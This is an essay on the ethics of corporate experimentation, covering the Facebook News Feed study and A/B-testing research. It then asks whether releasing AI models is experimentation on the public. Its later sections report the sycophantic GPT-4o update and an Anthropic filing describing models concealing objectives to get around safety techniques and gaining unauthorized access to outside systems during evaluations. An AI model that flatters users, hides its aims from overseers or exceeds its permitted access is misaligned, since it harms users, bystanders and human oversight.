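Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and his two coauthors were at Cornell University when the experiment took place. All three designed the study and wrote the paper, but only Kramer ran the experiment and analyzed the data. Cornell's IRB decided that the project didn't fall under the university's program for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. According to the paper, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Accepting a general policy doesn't meet the Belmont Report's standard for informed consent, because users who do so learn nothing about a particular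 study or its risks.

The paper appeared in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and caused an outcry. In July the journal published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma, the editor in chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule didn't prevent the authors from using Facebook's data. But PNAS's policy is to follow the rule, and Verma was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Verma still defended the decision to publish. Facebook later apologized and promised to revise its internal review, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*.

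People were similarly angry to learn that the dating site OkCupid had briefly told some pairs of users they were good matches even though its algorithm had predicted the opposite. The company wanted to compare the algorithm with the power of suggestion.

### Meyer's argument

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thought much of this outrage was mistaken. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) called this mistake the "A/B illusion", in which people judge a comparison of two practices more harshly than imposing either one on everybody untested. Meyer told Nautilus that Facebook had radically changed how people express themselves just by launching its site, with unknown effects on their mental health, and that nobody had called for a federal investigation of that.

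Meyer's blog post *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* expands on a newspaper article written with the psychologist Christopher Chabris. It gives the example of a chief executive whose employees aren't saving enough for retirement. The executive suspects they would save more if the company's annual letter told them how much colleagues of the same age were saving. If the company put this in everyone's letter and savings rose, the cause might be the letter, wages or the stock market. To find out, the company would have to send the new letter to a random half of the employees and the old one to the rest. It couldn't tell them about the comparison beforehand without changing how they responded.

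Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. The company may give version A to everybody without their consent.
2. The company may also give version B to everybody without their consent.
3. Nobody knows which version is better for the people who receive it.
4. In a test, each person receives either A or B, so the company does nothing to anyone that it couldn't have done anyway.
5. A test can show which version is better, and giving everybody the same version usually can't.
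6. So a test is no worse than giving everybody A or B untested, and it is usually better.

The argument depends on the first two premises. If imposing a version on everybody would be wrong, imposing it on half of them is also wrong, and the later steps don't change that. Meyer accepts this condition and gives the example of Facebook adjusting its News Feed to swing an election. Facebook shouldn't be trying to move votes, even in a test to learn how many it had moved.

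Meyer also requires that the risk be low and that the purpose be to learn how a practice affects the people subject to it, not to answer an unrelated scientific question or get more money out of them. Meyer would let the company skip consent only if asking would spoil the result, not merely because asking is inconvenient.

The argument works well for a test that Pearson Education ran on its teaching software. Pearson randomly assigned schools to three versions, two of which displayed encouraging messages while students worked on problems. The third displayed none, like the software Pearson had been selling without complaint. The test drew public criticism, but Pearson could have added the messages for every student, or left them out, without asking students' permission. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so if Pearson had trusted its instincts and added them for everyone,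 it would probably have made the product worse.

It is less clear whether the argument covers Facebook. Meyer points out that for several years researchers had disagreed about whether the News Feed was bad for people. Some thought friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives, others blamed gloomy posts, and others found no effect. Only Facebook could run an experiment big enough to settle this, and Meyer thinks it would have exploited its users by ignoring the evidence and carrying on. That is a good reason to study the feed, but the first two premises also require that Facebook could acceptably have hidden up to 90% of friends' cheerful posts from everybody for a week. Meyer answers that the altered feeds differed little from what people would have seen in an ordinary week. That is more plausible for users who lost 10% of those posts than for users who lost 90%.

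### Do people object to the test or to what is in it?

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) reported 16 studies, with 5,873 participants in total, on whether people really suffer from an A/B illusion. Most participants were US residents recruited online, and the rest were health care providers at Geisinger, the health system where Meyer worked. Each participant read a short story about someone with a problem to solve, and rated that person's decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Some participants read that the person had chosen policy A for everybody, some that the person had chosen policy B for everybody, and some that the person had decided to run a randomized experiment comparing the two. None of the versions mentioned consent.

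One story resembled the Michigan checklist project. A hospital director wants to reduce catheter infections by reminding doctors of the standard precautions, either on the back of their badges or on posters. On average, participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35, and an experiment comparing the two only 2.74.

In another story, a doctor chooses between two approved blood pressure drugs, and participants again rated an experiment comparing the drugs well below prescribing either one. The researchers then changed the setting to a walk-in clinic where some doctors always prescribe drug A, others always prescribe drug B, and patients see whoever is free, so chance decides each patient's drug even without an experiment. The gap in ratings shrank by about 30%. When the researchers repeated this study with a different online panel, the gap was much smaller and just missed statistical significance.

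The Geisinger providers disliked the experiments about as much as everyone else did. This is surprising because 98% of respondents to an earlier Geisinger survey had endorsed the idea of a learning health system, which depends on such comparisons.

Meyer and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings, and analyzed the answers in four of the studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or informed the people in it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everybody made this complaint, although the patients had no more say under a policy. Of those who read about an experiment, 24% objected to "experimenting" itself, using phrases like "guinea pigs", compared with one of the 791 people who read about a policy. Overall, 9.5% of participants thought that experts already knew what worked, or ought to. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments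 Make People Uneasy?* (2019) suggests that people may be bothered when an expert admits to not knowing. Nowhere near a majority gave any single explanation, so the lack of consent can't be the main reason people disliked these experiments.

*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion in six studies of corporate policies. People accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If they objected to one of the policies, they also objected to the experiment, but less than to the policy alone. In Esade's interview *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Uri Simonsohn gives the example of a company that wants its employees to exercise. People don't mind a test that pays some employees €5 for going to the gym and others nothing, but they object to one that fines some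 employees for not going, because they think an employer shouldn't charge such a fine at all.

Meyer and colleagues showed each person one decision and compared average ratings across groups, while Mislavsky and colleagues had the same people rate both policies and then compared the experiment with whichever policy each person liked less. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain why this difference matters with an example. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. Serving everybody a dairy dessert is objectionable to 30%, and so is serving everybody a peanut dessert. But an experiment that randomly assigns people to one or the other is objectionable to 60%, even if nobody has anything against experiments.

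The questions differed as well. Meyer and colleagues asked how appropriate a decision was, while Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2018) planned to ask "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?" in one preregistered *Critical Condition* study. Someone might call a decision okay but not appropriate, particularly when the stakes are low.

The dessert problem could account for much of what Meyer and colleagues found outside medicine. They reported the share of people who objected to each decision in seven nonmedical stories. The last column of this table adds the objections to A and B, which gives the largest share that could object to at least one of the two policies:

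| Story | Objected to A | Objected to B | Objected to the experiment | A and B added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-driving car design | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
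| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

In six of the seven stories, the figure for objections to the experiment is lower than the sum in the last column, and in the poverty story the two are almost equal. So objections to the policies could in principle explain all the objections to the experiments, but only if hardly anyone objected to both policies, and some people surely did.

Dietvorst and colleagues tried to allow for this overlap. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each story, and used these ratings to estimate how the original participants would have rated the policy they didn't see. On this estimate, the average rating was 3.44 for each person's less favored policy and 3.48 for the experiments. Other plausible assumptions put the first figure between 3.40 and 3.51, so the two were about equal and the aversion to experiments disappeared. Meyer's team did not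 accept that their analysis had contained an error. They described the reanalysis as an additional exercise that combined new and old data to reach a different conclusion.

The reanalysis left out the hospital and blood pressure stories. Dietvorst and colleagues thought these had a different flaw, because the experiment changed more than the method of assignment. In the experiment, unlike in the other versions, the hospital director knows of two ways to prevent deadly infections and withholds one from each patient without giving a reason. The doctor seems unsure how to treat patients and may be breaking the law by running a trial without oversight. This criticism is reasonable, but real experiments also reveal that the person in charge is uncertain, so a study that removed this feature would miss part of what people react to.

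### Replications and real choices

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) used their critics' measure in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, having 1,955 people rate policy A, policy B and the experiment side by side in one of five stories. In four of the five, people on average rated the experiment below their own less favored policy. In the genetic testing story, for example, the experiment scored 3.17 and the less favored policy 3.65. The experiment did better only in the story about self-driving cars. Across all five stories, 24% of participants called the experiment inappropriate without objecting to either policy, so the dessert problem can't explain their answers.

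But these participants disagreed with one another. When asked to rank the three options, 44% put the experiment last and 37% put it first. In the walk-in clinic story, 59% put the experiment first, even though its average rating was lower than either drug's.

Other researchers then changed the stories. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) presented work by Mažar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they ran seven studies, adding participants from several Western countries, changing some of the wording and offering more ways to respond. They found an aversion to experiments only in the study that copied the original exactly.

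Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the other six studies had changed too many things at once. Participants evaluated several hospitals instead of one doctor, on six scales instead of one, and read about past decisions instead of present ones. Nobody can tell which change mattered, and participants may have stopped paying attention. The debate continued into May 2024, when PNAS printed *Reply to Vogt et al*, whose subtitle is a question about what it means for a phenomenon to generalize.

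Six altered studies can't cancel an exact replication, as Bas and colleagues rightly say, but they do suggest that the reaction depends heavily on how someone tells the story, as does a larger set of studies. For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the story, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both policies, and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. People showed clear aversion to experiments on most of the non-drug measures, such as masking rules, but no significant aversion to trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. One possible reason is that the disease was new, so nobody could suppose that doctors already knew which drug worked.

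People are also more willing to choose an experiment than to call it the most moral option. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, worked with a German program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. They asked one group of people which of three approaches was the most morally appropriate, and 39% picked the randomized experiment, but 61% said they would choose it if the decision were theirs. Another 500 people then voted, knowing that one randomly drawn vote could decide what happened to 200 real households, and 72% of them chose the experiment. So did 67% of 75 policy experts and practitioners.

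The voters may have wanted good information because some of them could later earn money by predicting the results, but making this more likely hardly changed their votes. More importantly, they were voting to experiment on other people, and someone who would run a test on 200 strangers might still resent being a subject in it.

Surveys about government policy find broad support for experiments. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,114 Dutch voters, and a majority approved of experimenting with five of six proposed policies. About a third agreed that lack of informed consent was a concern, and about a third disagreed. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* reports high support among the US public too, even after people learned that a popular program didn't work, but policymakers wanted fewer experiments after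 learning this.

A substantial minority of people object to comparing two things they would accept separately, most clearly in medical scenarios, but the public as a whole is not averse to experiments. A company or hospital that fears this minority's objections may decide not to test at all. These attitudes don't settle whether a particular test is ethical, since a test that everybody liked could still be dangerous. Meyer's numbered argument also doesn't depend on anyone being under an illusion.

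### Deception, harm and the company's own purposes

Most ethical objections to corporate tests are to one of the premises. OkCupid, for example, told people something its own algorithm indicated was false. Telling every user the same thing would have been just as wrong, so the first two premises fail and the argument can't justify the test.

Facebook's case is less clear, because it didn't make a false statement. It already chose which posts people saw, and for a week it chose them on a basis people wouldn't have expected. Some concealment is unavoidable if telling people would change how they behave. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends that researchers who want to test deceptive or manipulative messages do it on a website they control instead of a social media platform, so that they can ask for consent or explain the study afterward.

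The law professor James Grimmelmann worried that readers would take Meyer and Chabris's article as permission to avoid ethics boards. The article had mentioned that some managers won't tell employees about an experiment even after it ends, for fear of angering them, and that ethics boards may then refuse to approve it. Meyer replied that this was a reason to overcome the A/B illusion, not to evade review. Meyer was the best-known defender of the Facebook experiment, but had already argued in *Nature*, with five other ethicists, that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought IRB review voluntarily and told the users afterward. Meyer thinks that when researchers don't ask people to weigh a risk for themselves, someone with less at stake in the study than the researchers should weigh it for them.

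Another objection is that Facebook deliberately made some people sadder. If Facebook had known that hiding cheerful posts would do this, the third premise would fail, because it would already have known that one version was worse. But the evidence conflicted, and some researchers would have predicted that those users would feel better. Researchers often test something because they suspect it might be harmful, as they did with the oxygen targets for premature infants. That suspicion makes it more important to keep the test small, watch for harm and stop early. It also makes it more important to tell people, because they would want to know about a risk that the company takes seriously.

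Companies also test people for the company's benefit. Ryan Calo, another law professor, pointed out that firms sometimes test how much money they can extract from customers. Meyer's argument excludes such tests and is meant for cases like that of Riot Games, which ran randomized tests in its online game *League of Legends* to find out what reduced harassment among players. The players tested came from the same group that would benefit from the answer, and the company was fairly open about the tests.

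Levine's argument about divided loyalty is weaker here than in medicine. Facebook designs even its ordinary News Feed to hold people's attention, and users never had a patient's reason to trust it, so a user loses less in a test than a patient does in a trial. Jonas's complaint applies better, because Facebook's users stood in for people in general in a published paper about human emotion, and they had no chance to decide whether they cared about the paper's question.

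Mary Gray, who studies technology and society, answered the article by noting how bad it is to be the subject of scientific experiments. Meyer agreed that researchers have often used vulnerable people in studies that could never benefit them, as at Tuskegee. But Meyer argued that if a company's users are vulnerable, people should be just as worried when the company imposes an untested change on every user.

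But if testing a product without consent and launching it without consent are equally bad, perhaps the company should have to justify both. Faden and colleagues had made a similar point about hospitals. Meyer agrees when an innovation is likely enough to do serious harm, and would then require trials on small groups before release, as for new drugs. For most changes, Meyer thinks this is impractical, because nothing would ever happen if everyone had to wait for a randomized trial. Meyer also acknowledges that online tests are unusually quick and cheap, so internet companies have less excuse than most for launching things untested.

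### What a small test would save

Suppose a company with 10 million users has built a new feature that may cause insomnia. The company doesn't know it, but the feature would cause insomnia in 1% of users. Another 5% have insomnia for other reasons.

The company could launch the feature for everybody. Or it could first pick 100,000 users at random, give the feature to half of them, leave the other half with the old version, and ask all of them how they are sleeping:

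| | Launch to everybody | Test on 100,000 first |
|---|---|---|
| Users who get the feature | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Users the feature harms | 100,000 | 500 |
| Users with insomnia from any cause | 600,000, up from 500,000 | 3,000 with the feature and 2,500 without it |
| What the company can conclude | Insomnia has risen, for unknown reasons | The feature very probably causes insomnia |

After a full launch, a company would notice insomnia rising from 5% to 6% only if it surveyed users about their sleep. Even then, it would have no group without the feature for comparison, so it couldn't easily tell whether the feature had caused the increase or something else had, such as a heat wave or a month of alarming news.

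In the test, the same heat wave would affect both halves, but the group with the feature would have about 500 more cases. Chance alone would typically make two groups of this size differ by about 70 cases, so a difference of 500 is very hard to explain by luck. The company could estimate that the feature harms between 0.7% and 1.3% of users. If it then dropped the feature, it would spare 99,500 people that harm.

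The drawback of the test is that if the feature turned out to be harmless and useful, almost 10 million people would have waited for it while the test ran. That delay matters little for most features, though it would matter more for one that warned people of a medical emergency.

The test would be much less useful if the harm were rarer. If the feature kept 1 user in 1,000 awake, the test would include about 50 extra cases, which the company couldn't distinguish from chance, and a launch would harm 10,000 people. If the feature caused a life-threatening reaction in 1 user in 100,000, the test would have about a 61% chance of including no such case, and a launch would cause about 100. Harm that takes a year to develop wouldn't appear in a two-week test of any size. To detect such harms, the company would have to run a bigger or longer test, or release the feature in stages and keep some users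 on the old version throughout. It would also have to measure the right thing, which is easy to get wrong, as OpenAI learned when it released an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

Facebook couldn't have spared anyone in this way in 2012, because people had been using the News Feed for years. Meyer's argument is about what a company should do when a practice is already in place and nobody knows its effects. A company that hasn't launched yet needs only 50,000 people to try the feature, so it could ask for volunteers and randomly assign them. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people who have heard about a risk of insomnia may lose sleep worrying about it, but drug companies run trials despite the same problems.

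A company also can't defend a secret test by saying it could have launched the feature to everybody if it has good reason to think the feature will harm 1% of users. Keeping 100,000 people awake without warning them would have been wrong, so the first two premises don't hold. The small test is far better than the launch, but the company still has to explain why it didn't ask the 50,000.

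## Is releasing an AI model an experiment on the public?

AI developers often test a new model on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. They also monitor the model after the full release and revise it based on what they see, so critics call the release itself an experiment on the public. The word "experiment" was already common in arguments about AI. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Mollen 2025, *LLMs beyond the lab*).

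The moral charge that releasing an AI model is an experiment on the public depends on what "experiment" means, which is a separate question from whether the law would count the release as research. People use the word in at least three ways. It can mean a controlled study, which changes something for some people but not others and compares the results, as Facebook did with its News Feed. It can also mean organized learning without a comparison group, in which a developer releases a product, collects information about how people use it, and revises it accordingly. In the loosest sense, any launch is an experiment if nobody can tell beforehand how it will affect people, even if nobody plans to keep records.

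### Society as the laboratory

Scholars have also used "experiment" in this loose sense. In a 1983 textbook, the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation. A bridge or a reactor goes into use before its designers know everything about how it will behave, and they learn the rest while the people who live with it bear the risk. Martin and Schinzinger thought engineers therefore owed those people something like informed consent. The sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued in 1994 that some risks of a technology appear only in use, so society becomes the laboratory and bears the risks of research.

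In 2016 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel turned this idea into a set of conditions for acceptable experiments, based on four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. There should be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and whoever runs the experiment should limit the damage by monitoring it, expanding it in deliberate steps, and being able and willing to stop it. The people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to leave. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, vulnerable people should have extra protection, and the organizers should reverse any harm or compensate for it.

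The philosopher Martin Peterson considers the whole idea essentially irrelevant, according to Mollen's summary of the dispute. One argument for this view is that if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the danger is a reason to fix or withdraw it, whether or not its release is called an experiment. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others object that the word "experiment" loses its analytical value when it is applied this broadly. New laws, restaurants and marriages all have uncertain results, and if they are all experiments, the word no longer identifies anything that needs special rules.

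These objections are convincing against loose uses of the word "experiment", but less convincing against organized learning. A developer that sets out to learn from its users has a purpose besides serving them, which is what Levine thought separated research from care. It also decides how many people to expose, what to record and when to stop, and others can judge those decisions. Van de Poel's conditions can help them do so even if they agree with Peterson, because a company can ask whether it could stop a risky launch without settling whether the launch is an experiment.

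### What laboratory tests leave out

Mollen sets the social-experiment idea aside in a footnote and considers the narrower topic of research on AI systems in the settings where people will use them. Such research may just be an attempt to get the technology working in a school or an office, and it often has no control group or hypothesis.

Mollen thinks developers need this research because they can't learn enough from laboratory tests. The usual test is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Stanford's HELM benchmark, for example, scores language models on qualities such as accuracy, bias and abusive language in tasks such as answering questions and summarizing text. But testers can only look for abilities they already suspect, and a model that does well on set questions may do badly in a real workplace. A benchmark for "fairness" or "safety" may also not clearly define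 those words. And some consequences, such as lost jobs, depend on what employers do with a model, so nobody can find them by testing the model alone.

Forecasting isn't much better, because a technology's social effects are hard to predict while it is new, and by the time they are visible, the technology is hard to change. Mollen argues that language models worsen this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, because they are so large that nobody fully understands how they produce their answers, and because bigger versions may have abilities that smaller ones lacked. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities appear suddenly, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can list in advance everything a model can do.

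Developers agree that their tests are incomplete. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its "evals won't catch everything" and that "real-world use helps us spot problems". In *Societal Impacts*, Anthropic describes the work of one of its research teams: "We measure Claude's effect on how people think, work, and relate to one another". The company uses what the team learns to improve its models and products. Releasing AI systems in steps and revising them based on public use is called iterative deployment, and by these descriptions it is organized learning.

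Releasing models in steps began partly as a precaution. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, holding back the more capable versions at first, and offered the next model, GPT-3, through a platform. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* contrasts this with AI researchers' custom of putting their models online for anyone to download. Those models had a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people treated them as scientific results rather than hazardous machines. The difference matters for safety because a developer can revise or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

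Mollen's argument also supports small trials better than general release. Mollen's examples include New York City public schools trying language models for lesson planning and the US Defense Department comparing five models on tasks such as finding internal information. Mollen also cites van de Poel's point that harm in a small, closely watched trial is likely to be smaller and easier to correct. The need for knowledge can justify exposing enough people to learn something, but it doesn't by itself justify exposing all ChatGPT users within two days, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

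### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had offered the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 and updated it regularly. To make an update, the company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The score combines several "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

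The April 2025 update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

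OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The model did well on most of the automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, a risk staff had been discussing for some time, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results, and it chose to release the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

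The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the episode (copied on the Longterm Wiki). *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

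The A/B test was a controlled study, and it came before the general release, as Meyer recommends. It failed because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. Flattery can improve all of these, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same clicks. A bigger test would only have confirmed that people liked the update. To find the problem, OpenAI would have had to test something else, such as whether the model agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

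The episode supports Mollen up to a point, since two days of public use revealed what the company's checks had missed. But OpenAI's own published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, its testers had noticed something odd, and it decided afterward to test for sycophancy before future launches. It could probably have found this flaw without releasing it. Measured against some of van de Poel's conditions, the update did well on monitoring and stopping and badly on telling people:

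| Condition | The April 2025 update |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Probably not met, because OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy |
| Monitoring | Met: staff watched feedback and early use over the weekend |
| Expansion in deliberate steps | Partly met: a small A/B test, then a full rollout in two days |
| Ability and willingness to stop | Met: OpenAI began the rollback four days after the rollout started |
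| Informing the people exposed | Not met: OpenAI expected a subtle change and didn't proactively announce it |
| Extra protection for vulnerable people | Partly met: OpenAI tested answers about suicide and health, but its work on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch process |

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let some users opt in to an "alpha" test before certain launches. These changes address most of the weak points in the table, but they came too late for anyone who may have quit a job or ended a relationship that weekend with the model's encouragement. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

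### Harm, benefit, choice and fairness

Mollen sorts the ethical concerns about real-world AI research under the same four principles that van de Poel used. The first is avoiding harm. In an ordinary setting, researchers may be unable to predict whom a system will affect or find out afterward whom it hurt, and they can't compensate people they can't identify. Mollen also doubts that spotting a problem early will lead to a repair. A language model has no single faulty part to redesign, as a car might, and an organization that only pays for access can't change the model at all. Mollen thinks monitoring might at best lead to a recall. OpenAI did slightly better in 2025, when its new instructions helped within hours, but it still had to recall the update.

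The principle of doing good requires a reasonable belief that the research will benefit society. Mollen worries that private companies increasingly decide what anyone learns about AI, and may prefer questions whose answers make money. Anthropic partly concedes this in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), writing that data on how people use AI is "concentrated in a handful of labs" and that the analyses labs publish often answer the labs' own questions.

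Respecting people's autonomy is difficult because they may not know they are part of a test. Even if they know, they may have no practical way to refuse a system that their employer or a government office is trying out. Justice is also a concern because companies may run tests where oversight is weakest or people know least about the risks. The people who bear those risks may get little in return if companies keep what they learn to themselves.

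Mollen suggests binding rules and better ethical training for researchers. One model for such rules is the European Union's AI Act, which sets conditions for some real-world tests of high-risk systems, including informed consent and a registered plan. Those conditions suit a school trial, where the organizers have a list of the students. But Mollen acknowledges that consent is hard to obtain when researchers can't identify their subjects, and that is normally the case when a company releases a chatbot to the public.

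In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, makes the broader accusation that companies and public bodies have turned whole populations into laboratories. Organizations have tried out biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, African mobile phone companies have offered their customers to firms that want to test financial technology, and families have received free housing in exchange for taking part in a permanent marketing experiment. Software firms practice what Taylor calls "continual beta", never finishing a product and watching people use it in real time. Taylor considers generative AI an extreme case because no formal mechanism exists for weighing its possible harms beforehand.

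These examples involve different wrongs. A refugee who needs aid can hardly turn down the payment system that delivers it. The families in free housing at least agreed to a bargain, and most people who open ChatGPT could easily do without it. Coercion therefore describes the camps much better than the chatbot. Taylor's criticism of regulation applies more widely. Much regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, although a user can't inspect the model or know when the company has changed it.

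### Anthropic's customers and its securities filing

In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the New Republic made the accusation in the headline of Barnes (2026), *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The article begins with the company's registration statement, which a business files with US securities regulators before its first public sale of stock. The subheading acknowledges that Anthropic has made an effort to ensure its products are safe, but says "troubling questions remain".

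Parts of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, support the headline. The company warned that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that the company might become less able to measure how well the models' aims match the intended ones, in a passage quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also warned that a flaw in one version of Claude could pass into later versions, compound, and be hard to detect, in a statement reproduced by Carpenter (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*.

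Anthropic expects that it might miss such flaws, so it is releasing products under real uncertainty. It also studies what happens next and revises its models. Its customers are therefore test subjects in the sense that the company learns from them in an organized way. They are subjects of a controlled study only when the company compares versions of a model on them. The warnings are weaker evidence of how dangerous the products are. Companies have a legal reason to list anything that could go wrong, because investors who lose money may sue over an undisclosed risk.

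The filing is better evidence about past events. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

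These were literally tests, but "customers" is the wrong word for the people they affected, who may never have used Claude. The incidents also complicate the choice between testing in a laboratory and learning from the public, because an evaluation meant to stay inside the company can reach strangers if the model can get out of the test environment.

### The case for calling it ordinary business

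Developers can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that adults choose to use chatbots and can stop at any time, and that all firms learn from their customers. A restaurant drops a dish that diners often leave uneaten, and a carmaker studies warranty claims to find faulty parts. Few people would call these diners or drivers experimental subjects, and customers would be worse off if companies ignored this information. If learning from customers brought special duties, a developer could avoid them by not studying how people use its model, which is much the same perverse incentive that Gawande saw in the rules for hospitals.

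Consumer law also governs these products. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. People injured by a defective product can often sue its maker, though lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product. These rules apply whether or not the company was trying to learn anything, so they avoid the double standard that critics see in the Belmont line.

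This argument is strong when someone uses a chatbot to plan dinner, but weaker when the company changes the product after the customer has chosen it, as OpenAI did without an announcement. It also assumes that customers can tell when a product is bad, but people who get flattering advice may be pleased with it, as OpenAI's A/B test suggested. Lawsuits come only after an injury, and the injured person generally has to prove what caused it. The families who sued over the SUPPORT trial lost because they could not prove this, and it would be hard to prove for someone who made a bad decision with a chatbot's encouragement and might have made it anyway.

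### People who never chose the system

The argument from choice doesn't apply to an office worker whose employer installs an AI system, or to someone whose angry spouse gets encouragement from one. Taylor mentions lawyers who filed AI-drafted briefs citing cases that don't exist. The lawyers chose the software, but their clients may not have known about it, and the opposing side had to deal with the result. Taylor adds that companies are building generative AI into the basic layers of software that people can hardly avoid, so even opting out is getting harder.

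The comparison with other firms doesn't help much here either. A customer who puts up with an unfinished product at least gets some use from it and will probably get a better version later, but the person whose information Anthropic's model reached got nothing in exchange for the risk.

Consumer law does more for bystanders, because American courts have often let them sue over defective products they didn't buy. But a bystander first has to find out that an AI system was involved and whose it was, and there has to be enough money to pay the claim. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A right to compensation might therefore be worth very little after such an incident.

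Asking every bystander for consent would not work, since one refusal could stop any release. Pedestrians don't consent to new car models, although cars sometimes kill them. Governments instead set safety standards and speed limits and require drivers to carry insurance. Van de Poel's condition that a democratically legitimate body approve an experiment takes the same approach, and it offers one way to act on Levine's suggestion in 1975 that society might sometimes deserve a chance to consent. Such approval works best when the people at risk can vote for the body that decides. A developer in California can release a model over the internet to people in dozens of countries on the same day, and most of those people can't vote in California or in U.S. federal elections.

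## Do training and releasing a frontier model meet the legal definitions?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A company trains one in several stages, tests it, releases it and watches what happens, and these steps don't all have to be classified the same way under the Common Rule. In 2008 OHRP divided Pronovost's checklist project into pieces and classified each one separately, and the same method works here. A step counts as research on people only if it is systematic, aims to produce generalizable knowledge and gathers information about living people.

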